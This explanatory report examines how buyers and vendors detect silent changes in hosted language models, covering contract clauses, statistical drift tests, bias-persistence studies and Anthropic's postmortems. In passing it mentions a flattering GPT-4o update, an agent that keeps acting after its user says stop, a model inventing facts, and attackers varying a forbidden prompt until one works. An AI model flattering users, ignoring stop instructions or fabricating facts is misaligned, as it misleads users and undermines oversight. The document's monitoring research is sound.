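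Nvidia's principle works well for confidentiality, because a company that never sees the data can't leak it, but it works poorly for correction. The developer of an open-weight model may be the party best able to retrain it, yet under this principle the developer has no duties to the government, while a hosting company that can't repair the weights has several. A vendor that serves its model through an API does handle the data, so the clause can still cover it as a subcontractor.

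The final text got a warmer reception outside industry. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) takes its title from the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, to GSA's removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles". The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", however, and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that meant. Her concern applies to any buyer with the power to test and suspend. An insurer could report every approved claim over $50,000 as a fault, and a vendor that "corrected" its model in response would help the insurer cheat its customers. Contracts should therefore define what counts as a fault before testing begins.

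### How far the promises hold

The government's seven-day deadline starts when the contractor identifies a harmful change, not when the change takes effect, so a vendor that never checked for harm would never have to send a notice. Suppose a vendor adjusted a filter, took three weeks to notice the harm, and then used the full seven days. At the insurer's rate of 60 extra wrongful denials a day, there would have been 1,680 extra wrongful denials before the notice arrived.

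The EU's wording is better because Article 20 applies when a provider has reason to consider its system non-compliant, so a provider can't escape the duty by failing to draw the obvious conclusion. Buyers can get some of the same effect by running their own tests and sending the vendor the results. Once a vendor has a report showing that its system approves a claim written in plain words but denies the same claim written in medical terms, it can hardly say that it has not identified a problem.

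The phrase "reasonable efforts" is also weak. Zava warns buyers not to read it as a guarantee of access to the successor. A vendor short of computing power could say that running two models at once was unreasonable, and the buyer would have to dispute that while knowing little about the vendor's capacity.

A vendor sometimes ought to withdraw a model immediately, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, and sometimes has no choice, as when the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. An absolute promise to keep the old model available alongside the new one for 30 days would be reckless in the first case and impossible to keep in the second. A better contract would guarantee an overlap, list exceptions such as serious safety risks and government orders, and require the vendor to show that an exception applied.

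Resellers are harder to deal with because they make promises about a model that another company controls. GSA therefore imposes a weaker duty on them for retirements. When another company decides to retire a model, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days of hearing it and make its best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. This is fair to the reseller, but the buyer's protection then depends on how much notice the vendor gives, which varies.

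Supporters of GSA's approach can reply that the reseller chose the vendor, and that a reseller held responsible for late notices has a reason to prefer vendors that give early notice and to demand good terms from them. This argument is strong when several vendors would meet the buyer's needs, but weak when the buyer has insisted on one particular model. It would then be simpler for the vendor to notify everyone directly, since a public log of changes to filters and defaults takes about as much work to write for a thousand customers as for one.

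Small buyers have the least bargaining power. The US government can ask a vendor for special testing tools, but an insurer with 100 claims a day will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms or find another vendor. Zava recommends that private companies copy the structure of GSA's clause when they renew their contracts, without assuming they have GSA's bargaining power.

Small companies may not need as much bargaining power as a federal agency to get similar terms. Once a vendor has built a way for federal agencies to use two models side by side, offering it to other customers should be relatively cheap. Trade associations could negotiate standard terms for many small members at once. The EU's AI Office can also publish voluntary model terms for agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, and a small company could attach those to an order without paying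 a lawyer to draft its own. If vendors still refused, legislators could make a few of the terms compulsory, starting with notice of changes, since that requires no special work for each customer.

Access to both models would help even a buyer with almost no testing budget. The small insurer could rerun its last 3,000 claims, about a month's worth, through the old model and the successor. If the two disagreed on 3% of them, its staff would have 90 claims to review, at a cost of $3,600. Those 90 would include every claim that only the successor wrongly denied. The insurer could then decide whether to accept the successor, add an instruction to its prompt, or send certain claims to staff.

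This comparison needs two models that the insurer can call separately. When a vendor only changes a filter, the insurer has no second version to run the claims through. It can rely only on the answers it saved before the change and on the vendor's notice, if the vendor has detected the harm.

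## Can a deployer tell that the model has changed?

A deployer that gets no notice from its vendor can still look for changes by comparing the model's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour. For a few dollars a year, it can usually learn that something has changed. It needs reviewed cases to learn whether the change matters, and it usually needs the vendor to learn why the change happened.

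### How long ordinary reviews take

The hypothetical insurer reviews 200 random claims a day, and its rate of wrongful denials has risen from 2.0% to 2.6%. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of catching a rise this large (statisticians call this chance the test's power). The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of reviews it needs from before the change, and again from after it:

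n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 to the 80% power. The part in square brackets reflects how much the measured rates vary by chance. For the insurer,

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0253) ÷ 0.006² ≈ 9,800.

That takes 49 days at 200 reviews a day, and in that time the model wrongly denies 2,940 more claims than it would have at the old rate. Reviewing 1,000 claims a day would cut the wait to 10 days, but the insurer would still pay for 9,800 reviews, or $392,000 at $40 each. A smaller rise, to 2.3%, would take about half a year to detect at 200 reviews a day. An insurer with 100 claims a day would need 98 days to detect the rise to 2.6%, even if it reviewed every claim.

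The large insurer can shorten the wait by choosing more carefully what it compares.

| What the insurer compares | Reviews needed after the change | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Random claims, with an equal number from before | 9,800 | 49 |
| Random claims, with six months of earlier reviews | 6,250 | 31 |
| Random claims, sorted into 20 types | 145 of the affected type | 15 |
| Denied claims only | 1,320 | 7 |

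Sorting claims by type helps when a fault is concentrated in one type. If all 60 extra denials fall on the 500 injury claims that arrive each day, the error rate for injury claims rises from 2% to 14%, a jump that is hard to see in the overall average. (The table allows for the extra false alarms from checking 20 types at once.) Reviewing only denials helps because approved claims can't contain a wrongful denial. If the model used to deny one claim in ten, the share of denials that are wrong rises from 20% to about 25%. But this review would miss wrongful approvals.

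However the insurer samples its live claims, it can't tell from them alone whether the model changed or the claims did.

### Repeating a fixed test set

The insurer can avoid most of the wait by using claims it has already reviewed. It sets aside a few thousand with settled answers, runs them through the model, and saves the results along with the exact prompt and settings. Later it runs the same claims again with that prompt and those settings. No one has to review the claims again, so the comparison can be ready overnight. Because the claims are identical, a difference in the results can't be due to a change in the mix of claims, such as after a hailstorm.

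The insurer should then compare the two runs claim by claim, not just by their error rates. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test uses only the claims that the model got right in one run and wrong in the other, because the rest don't show whether it got worse. If the model is no worse, each of these claims is as likely to have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong, like a coin toss. Suppose 57 claims have become wrong and 31 have become right. A fair coin would give a split that uneven less than 1% of the time, so the model has probably got worse.

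A deployer can't always tell from the number of flipped answers alone whether a model has become less accurate. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon reran an unchanged model on the same or different hardware and software, and between 1.3% and 2.8% of its benchmark answers flipped without any real loss of accuracy. They also tested versions of the model that did some of their arithmetic less precisely to save computing power. Two had almost the same flip rate, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second was measurably less accurate than the original.

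Rearranging their formula for power gives the size of test set the insurer needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × flip rate ÷ (change in error rate)²

This is the earlier formula with the flip rate in place of the 0.045 in square brackets. At a flip rate of 2%, the insurer needs about 4,360 claims, which its own reviewers produce in 22 days. At 1%, it needs half as many. The 2,000-claim test set priced earlier would detect the rise a little less than half the time at a 2% flip rate. Running each claim several times and averaging the results would remove some of the noise.

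Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran a benchmark of 12,032 questions ten times with a little randomness and found that 5,604 never flipped. Removing these nearly halved the test but kept 86% and 89% of the flips that two of the altered models produced. Dropping questions this way is sensible when the change to the model resembles random noise, as lower precision does. The insurer should be more cautious, because a new filter for medical words could change the model's answers on injury claims that had never flipped before.

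A fixed test set also goes out of date. If a court ruling widens what the policy covers, for example, some of the saved answers become wrong. The set also can't reveal faults in how the model handles types of claims that the set doesn't contain. The insurer should therefore add new claims regularly and keep enough old ones for comparison.

### Comparing two samples of outputs

Many deployers use models to write letters or summaries, which have no single right answer, but these deployers can still test whether two samples of outputs plausibly came from the same system. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed one such test in *Model Equality Testing*, and later researchers have tried to make it cheaper to run.

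The deployer picks some prompts, say 25, and collects about ten answers to each. Later it does the same again with the same settings. It scores the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by lining them up and counting the positions where the characters match. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = (average similarity within the old sample) + (average similarity within the new sample) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new answers)

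If nothing has changed, an old answer resembles a new one as closely as it resembles another old one, so the result is near zero.

Suppose the old and new systems each judge the same borderline claim repeatedly, answering in one word. The old system approves it 90% of the time and the new one 60%. Two answers have similarity 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Two answers from the old system match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), two from the new system 52%, and one from each 58%. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

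In small samples, chance alone can push the result away from zero. To allow for this, the deployer can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate, perhaps a thousand times. If the real split gives a higher value than 95% of the random splits, the outputs have probably changed.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered by storing the weights less precisely or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-made. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. The test detected every complete swap of one model for another, except between closely related models in Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded about three quarters of the time.

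In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 differed measurably from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. (Liang disclosed that he co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested. All its services passed.)

That audit was possible because anyone can download Llama and run the original. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test that also requires the tester to run a reference copy. An insurer that rents a closed model has no such copy, so it has to collect its comparison answers before the model changes.

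### Cheaper alarms

A deployer that wants to check the model every hour needs a cheaper test than one that requires hundreds of passages of text. The latest methods use only a token or two of output, or a short choice.

To pick each token, a model calculates a probability for every token it knows, and some vendors return the highest of these as logarithms. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) sent models the single letter "x" and recorded these numbers for the first token of the reply. Because the numbers vary slightly between identical requests, the researchers compared averages and used a permutation test to check whether a difference could be due to chance. They could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. But only 23% of the services they reached through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the numbers.

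Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do without them. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two first tokens are almost tied. The odds between two tokens are

odds = e^(gap ÷ temperature)

where the gap is the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens, and temperature is a setting that controls randomness. At a temperature of 0.01, tied tokens have even odds, but a gap of just 0.05 makes one of them 148 times as likely as the other. A tiny change to the weights can therefore turn a prompt with two common answers into a prompt with one. To find border inputs, the researchers sent very short prompts three times each at zero temperature and kept those that got different answers. They found at least one for 78% of the 131 services they tried.

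Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, were concerned with resellers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. They ask a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours, because each model has its own favourites. They put five such questions 50 times each and compare the choices with a stored record of 1,000 answers per question. Each comparison gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance. They combine the five as

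T = average of tan[π × (½ − p)]

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to the total, but one of 0.001 adds 318. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, T is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005. The test can therefore detect a change from one question even when the others show no sign of it.

| Test | Output compared | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Passages of text | $146 a year, checking hourly | 0.67 |
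| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | Probabilities of the first token | $0.14 a year, checking hourly | 0.92 |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | First token after a border input | $2.20 a year, checking hourly | 0.90 |
| Miao and colleagues | Choices from short lists | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | Over 99.5% of decisions correct |

The first three accuracy figures give the probability that an altered model gets a higher alarm score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They come from tests on open models with deliberate alterations, many of them very small. The figure from Miao and colleagues covers four current models and complete swaps, which are easier to catch, so it does not show that their test is the best.

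These alarms have also flagged changes in live services. The 2025 study checked 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None was on OpenAI's 19 services, although one was on GPT-4o as served by Microsoft's Azure. The 2026 study monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One matched a public changelog showing that Together AI had redirected an older Mistral model to an entirely different one.

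Even so, the insurer could miss the fault that affects it with any of the three cheap tests. A filter that reacts to medical words may have no effect on the letter "x" or on a choice of colour, so the insurer should include some real injury claims among its probes. A deployer whose model takes actions should test those too. *AgentProv* (2026), for example, applies the MMD to a model's choice of tools.

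An insurer that tests a model daily at the 5% level will get about 18 false alarms a year even if the model never changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) connects monitoring to change-point detection, statistical methods for catching a change quickly while limiting false alarms. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses e-values, scores that accumulate evidence over time. If nothing has changed, the expected score is at most 1, and a properly built running score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the deployer checks it.

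### Whether a change matters

The insurer can't tell from an alarm whether the change matters. A vendor could change the wording of every letter without affecting any claims. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two services' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in how far apart they scored on a coding test.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, caused an argument about whether a deployer can tell that a model has changed. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at it. Both models made more formatting mistakes when writing code. The versions were labelled by date, so the paper measured the effects of known updates rather than discovering a hidden one.

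Critics including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed the common view that the results proved GPT-4 was getting worse. They objected that the study had measured a change in behavior rather than a loss of ability. In June, GPT-4 tended to put formatting marks around its code, so its replies failed a test of whether they would run as written, even if the code was fine. On the prime number questions, a model that gives the same answer every time can score about 50% if half the numbers are prime.

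The critics were right that a change in format is not a loss of ability, but it can still do harm. If the insurer's software expects the single word "approve" and the model starts adding a polite sentence, claims may stop going through. The insurer could fix this with a line in the prompt or the software, and would waste its time asking the vendor to retrain the model.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou also checked how often a single version gave different answers to a repeated question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* gives the rates as 2.8% and 7.0%. A deployer should measure this ordinary variation in its own system before treating any difference as drift.

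### Facchini's three studies

Facchini's startup experiment tested whether a bias measured once was still there later. The models decided whether to invest and how much, and the pitch stayed the same within each study's comparisons. The founders' 36 names suggested different genders and origins. Their universities included three elite ones (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three others (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology).

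Facchini made 248,400 calls to models from five companies on three occasions: 14 September 2025, 14 September 2026, and 18 and 19 October 2026. Each run took 5,400 calls, 25 for each of 216 founder profiles. The main measure was Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

The first study tested GPT-4.1 for version drift by calling it under the same pinned name in both Septembers. The premium for an elite education fell from d = 0.47 to 0.37, or from about €17,000 to €13,000. A premium for French names disappeared, and a penalty for attending a British university shrank by 79%. In a joint test of nine such effects, the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005).

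No single effect survived the strictest correction, though. Testing nine effects makes it more likely that one will appear to change by chance, so Facchini required stronger evidence for each. The thousands of answers also covered only 36 names, which limits what they can show about founders in general. After accounting for both problems, the p-value for the fall in the elite premium was 0.585. The study is therefore good evidence that the pattern changed but weak evidence that this particular premium shrank. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the premium was 0.38, which suggests that the model's ordinary variation was smaller than the change over the year.

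The second study compared four models from 2025 with their successors. The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs, including repeats and a fifth company's model, but its size ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. Each successor's overall pattern of effects differed from that of the model it replaced.

With DeepSeek's successor model, the bias shifted from how much funding founders received towards whether they received any. Among founders who got funding, the elite advantage fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, but the gap in the chance of getting any funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported an improvement. With Mistral's models, the standardised gap, d, more than doubled, from 0.23 to 0.51, even though the gap in euros fell slightly, because the successor's investments varied much less. A deployer should therefore track the raw numbers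 as well as a standardised score.

One model also changed without being replaced. Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, and the rise did survive the correction. But Facchini reran each model only once, and part of the second Claude run was much slower than the rest, so it isn't clear whether this was a lasting change or noise.

The third study tested six models on six different pitches, from logistics software to health technology. The elite premium held up in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of the other five models, the size of the premium varied between pitches by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7. An insurer that measured a bias on roof claims could not assume the bias was equally large on injury claims.

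### Evidence anchoring

According to Facchini's theory of evidence anchoring, how long an audit result counts as evidence depends on whether the audited property belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and whether the accountable organisation controls when the model changes.

The theory predicts that if a rented model has a bias shared by its whole class, the bias will remain after the model is replaced, but the evidence about it will be out of date because the audit describes one model on one date. When the vendor changes the model, neither the deployer nor the regulator can tell from its replies that the audit is out of date, and Facchini's review of vendor documents found no binding duty to tell them. The deployer may end up explaining its current system with evidence about an earlier one. Facchini proposes auditing successive models as a class, or requiring vendors to give notice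 of changes and identify the model version in every reply.

The theory is most convincing about expiry. The evidence that biases persist is narrower, because Facchini wanted a property that was large and present in every model, which made it likely to survive. The insurer's filter problem might disappear with the vendor's next release. Facchini also wrote the theory after seeing the data from both Septembers, so the first two studies aren't independent tests of it. For three of the four successors, a year passed between the two measurements, so the difference may not be due to the replacement alone.

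In 2025, Facchini's software saved the name of the model it requested but not the name of the one that answered, and OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough to show which model had answered. The prompt files from both Septembers are identical, so a change in the prompt can't explain the results. Facchini still can't say whether OpenAI changed how it served GPT-4.1 or served a different model under that name. A deployer can avoid part of this problem by saving the model name returned with each reply, although that name won't reveal a new filter.

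### Finding the cause

A deployer can often work out which side a change came from. If errors on the insurer's live claims rise but results on its fixed test set stay the same, the claims have probably changed, or the fault affects a kind of claim that the set lacks. If results on the test set get worse and the insurer has not touched its prompt, documents or software, the change probably came from the vendor or the cloud company.

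The insurer can narrow down the cause further by running the test set on another pinned version. If both versions got worse on the same day, a shared filter or other serving change is more likely than new weights. If the same model is available from a second cloud company and works properly there, the first company's set-up is the most likely cause.

But the insurer can't confirm the cause from outputs alone. Miao and colleagues point out that a hidden instruction or an added search tool can set off their alarm even if the model hasn't changed. After finding suspected changes in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about them. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines whether outsiders can tell from vendors' public documents when a model changed, and warns that compliance documents may describe a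 different system from the one customers are using.

An insurer that ran a fixed test set of 4,360 claims every night would have a good chance of noticing the fault within days instead of 49 days later, even without knowing the cause. It could also send the vendor about 57 newly wrong claims, instead of the five bad cases its reviewers found on the first day. About 31 of the 57 would be ordinary noise, and the vendor would still have to find out what the others had in common.

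## Can a vendor find a fault without the deployer's data?

Many deployers will never send their vendor a file of failing cases, so the vendor has to look for faults with what it already has. It can usually find a fault that affects many customers, although Anthropic took weeks to explain two such episodes, in 2025 and 2026. It may never notice a fault that worsens only one insurer's decisions.

### What a vendor can see

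A vendor can run its own tests, for which it knows the right answers, before every release and whenever it changes a filter. But these tests only catch faults that somebody thought to test for. OpenAI, for example, had no test for flattery when it released its GPT-4o update. In an isolated installation, such as the Pentagon's copy of Claude, these tests may be the vendor's only way to find faults.

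In other cases, the vendor also has traffic statistics, such as reply length and the share of requests the model refuses. If the hypothetical insurer's faulty filter made the model refuse to process injury claims, refusals would jump and an engineer might investigate. But the model instead answers "deny" where it used to answer "approve", and the new reply is just as short and fast, so these statistics don't reveal the fault.

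Vendors also run classifiers, models that label traffic, mostly to catch misuse. Anthropic keeps some of these labels even for customers whose prompts and replies it doesn't store. But a classifier that looks for cyberattacks won't flag a wrongful denial.

The vendor's remaining source is complaints, including conversations that users choose to send as feedback. These are more useful because a person has judged the answer, but that person has to see the answer and recognise the mistake. A programmer who watches a coding agent edit the wrong file can do both in seconds, but a claimant who gets only a letter from the insurer may be unable to do either, and may not know that a vendor exists.

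The vendor can't learn from any of this how the case turned out. For example, it wouldn't know about a successful appeal unless the insurer told it.

### Six faults at Anthropic

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of faults that its users noticed before it understood them. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025 (Willison, 2025, quotes the main passages). *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers changes to Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in March and April 2026. Both episodes give evidence of how far a vendor can get in diagnosing a fault without its customers' cases.

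| Cause | Began | Ended | Traffic affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 5 August 2025 | 4 to about 16 September, as Anthropic rolled out corrected routing (later on Amazon Bedrock) | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Misconfigured servers produced stray text, such as Thai characters in English replies | 25 August 2025 | 2 September, by rollback | Some requests to three models |
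| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of the next token | Late August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, by rollback | Some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5, and possibly two other models |
| Claude Code's default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | 4 March 2026 | 7 April, when Anthropic restored it | Users who kept the default, as most did |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April, by a bug fix | Sessions that a user resumed after an hour's break |
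| A new instruction limited the length of replies | 16 April 2026 | 20 April, when Anthropic removed it | Claude Code users on three models |

Anthropic gave no percentages for the 2026 faults. It said only that each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so users seemed to be reporting a broad but inconsistent decline.

The 2025 reports were confusing for a similar reason. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and a bug could affect only one kind. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day a routine change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one request sent to the wrong server, while others saw nothing wrong. The company's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated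 mistakes".

Privacy controls slowed Anthropic's search for the bugs. They limit how and when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't sent as feedback, so engineers couldn't examine many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs.

Still, the 2025 episode is weaker evidence for sharing customer data than it seems. The faulty servers could answer any request badly, including Anthropic's own, so the company could have sent test questions through its live systems until it got a bad answer. It has since promised to run quality tests on those systems continuously.

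In 2026 Anthropic was well placed to find faults in Claude Code, because its own staff use it and its customers are programmers who complain loudly and precisely. The company began investigating reports of problems in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither its own use nor its tests reproduced the problems.

The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning was the hardest to find. It only affected sessions idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed its reasoning hid it in most of those sessions. Many employees were also using a different build from the public one. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the related code, and the model found the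 bug, so better tools might have caught it without customer data.

The same is true of the limit on reply length. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from it. Anthropic then ran a wider set of tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on every change to these instructions.

Before Anthropic changed Claude's reasoning effort, its tests had found that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster. The company thought the trade was worth it, but its users disagreed, and more testing wouldn't have settled the matter. A vendor could make the same mistake with the insurer's model, accepting a small loss of accuracy for a large gain in speed without knowing that the loss meant 60 more wrongful denials a day.

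Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that Anthropic's executives first attributed complaints about Claude Code to deliberate changes they had announced in a public changelog. Some users felt the company was telling them nothing was wrong. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code.

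The six faults lasted between four days and about six weeks, in settings where somebody was usually watching the output. The insurer's claims system is an automated pipeline, and a user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* pointed out that in such pipelines a drop in quality goes unnoticed until several tasks later.

### What the AMD logs showed

VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that on 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, filed an issue on Claude Code's GitHub page, where users report bugs. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as writing that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". She said her team had mined months of logs to find out why.

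Claude Code saves a record of each session on the user's computer, so a deployer can study its behaviour without the vendor's help. Laurenzo's analysis covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) gives an analysis with the same figures and says Claude produced it.

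The clearest measure was the number of files Claude read per edit, which fell from 6.6 in early February to 2.0 in mid-March. The share of edits to files that Claude hadn't recently read rose from 6% to 34%, and users interrupted it several times as often as before. These figures describe a change in behaviour far more precisely than "Claude feels less intelligent", though they don't prove that the code was worse.

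The analysis was right that Claude was reasoning less. Claude Code had begun to hide the model's reasoning, but each hidden passage still carried a signature whose length closely tracked the length of the reasoning. benvanik used these signatures to estimate that the typical passage had shrunk by 67% by late February. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that two changes would have affected this. Anthropic had begun letting Claude Opus 4.6 set the length of its own reasoning on 9 February, and had lowered the default effort in early March.

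The analysis wrongly identified the hiding of the reasoning as the cause. Cherny said this changed only what users could see. The analysis's own figures also suggest that hiding the reasoning was not the cause, since reads per edit dropped from 5.2 to 2.8 in mid-February, when users could still see all of the reasoning.

Some of the other evidence was weak too. A script that catches phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but its author had written it in response to the bad behaviour, so the lack of earlier matches means little. The user also went from running at most three sessions at a time in February to ten or more in March, across many new projects. This data drift could explain part of the change. The share of unread edits in the good period is based on about 1,160 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 in the bad one.

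InfoQ judged that the symptoms Laurenzo reported align closely with the three changes Anthropic identified as causes, but the dates fit less well. Her logs end on 1 April, two weeks before the third change, and much of the decline came before the first. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't explain the February decline.

Cherny later came closer to an explanation after a user sent the reference numbers of five conversations. Cherny read the conversations and found that Claude had made up facts, such as a software version, in turns where it had done no reasoning, but was right in turns where it had reasoned deeply. Anthropic's records showed that every request had been set to high effort, so the default setting wasn't the cause. Cherny suspected the system that lets the model choose how long to think.

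The user knew which facts were false, and Anthropic could see how much reasoning had gone into each turn. Five conversations were enough because the errors had something visible in common. The insurer's first five bad claims would be less useful, since four of them would probably have gone wrong anyway.

### How Clio works

A vendor can also study conversations in bulk without having employees read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system Anthropic built for this. Leaving out the features for browsing the results, it works in four steps:

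1. A model summarises each conversation, for example as "assess an injury claim", and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones together.
3. The software discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how private information could leak from such systems, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example.
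4. A model writes a description of each remaining group, and a further check removes any group whose description still contains private information. Analysts see only what is left.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final output. Clio costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations.

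Anthropic used Clio to find topics on which its safety classifiers triggered too often or not often enough, a fault much like the one in the insurer's filter. This method works when many users raise the topic.

A fault at one deployer can disappear at the third step. Suppose the vendor handles 10 million conversations a day and analyses a random 100,000 of them. That sample would include about five of the insurer's 500 daily injury claims, and fewer than one of those would be an extra wrongful denial. If the five formed their own group, a minimum group size of 50 conversations would exclude it. If they joined a larger group, such as "insurance paperwork", the group's average would hide the fault.

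The vendor could analyse all 10 million conversations for about $4,900 a day. The injury claims would then meet the minimum number of conversations, but they would still fail the minimum number of accounts because they all come from one. Lowering the account minimum would defeat its purpose, because Tamkin and colleagues count anything that could identify a specific organisation as private.

If twenty similar insurers had the same fault, their injury claims would contribute about 100 conversations to the sample and probably survive. Denials among them might rise from 10 to 22, assuming the model normally denies one claim in ten. An analyst who thought to look at denials would see the rise but couldn't tell whether the extra denials were wrong.

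The results published in 2024 excluded business and API customers. Anthropic has since applied the same method to a sample of API traffic for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use AI at work. Google researchers' Urania (2025) adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the results. This gives customers a stronger privacy guarantee but makes isolated faults even harder to find.

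A deployer could skip the third step by running such a system on its own traffic, because it has no reason to hide its own account from itself. It could also add the outcome of each case, which no vendor's version contains.

### What vendors may keep

This kind of analysis also depends on how long the vendor may keep conversations. The table gives the main terms from OpenAI, Anthropic's *API and data retention* and Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the company's most capable models.

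| Service | Standard retention | Zero data retention | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days | If OpenAI approves | OpenAI can exclude a model for a particular customer after written notice |
| Anthropic's API, most models | 30 days | On request | Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years |
| Anthropic's API, Claude Fable 5 to 5.2 and Mythos 5 to 5.2 | At least 30 days | For some customers, temporarily for Fable or through a new safeguards programme | As above |

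When OpenAI excludes a model, it may keep the customer's content in encrypted logs that its staff can't review unless the law requires it. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep flagged content and have people read it.

Anthropic says that when customers rent its strongest models through AWS or Google, the cloud company holds the retained data. That is a change from June, when AWS told customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 that it would share such data with the model's provider.

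Vendors want the deployer's data mainly to catch misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that thieves have used stolen customer credentials, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives one example closer to a fault, an agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop.

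OpenAI also has a more commercial interest in customers' data, and gives free tokens to those who agree to share their API traffic. An insurer could hardly accept that offer on behalf of its claimants.

Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule in June 2026, with Fable 5. It expected the rule to annoy customers used to zero retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests because it didn't want to expose its private questions, which left everyone without an independent check on the model.

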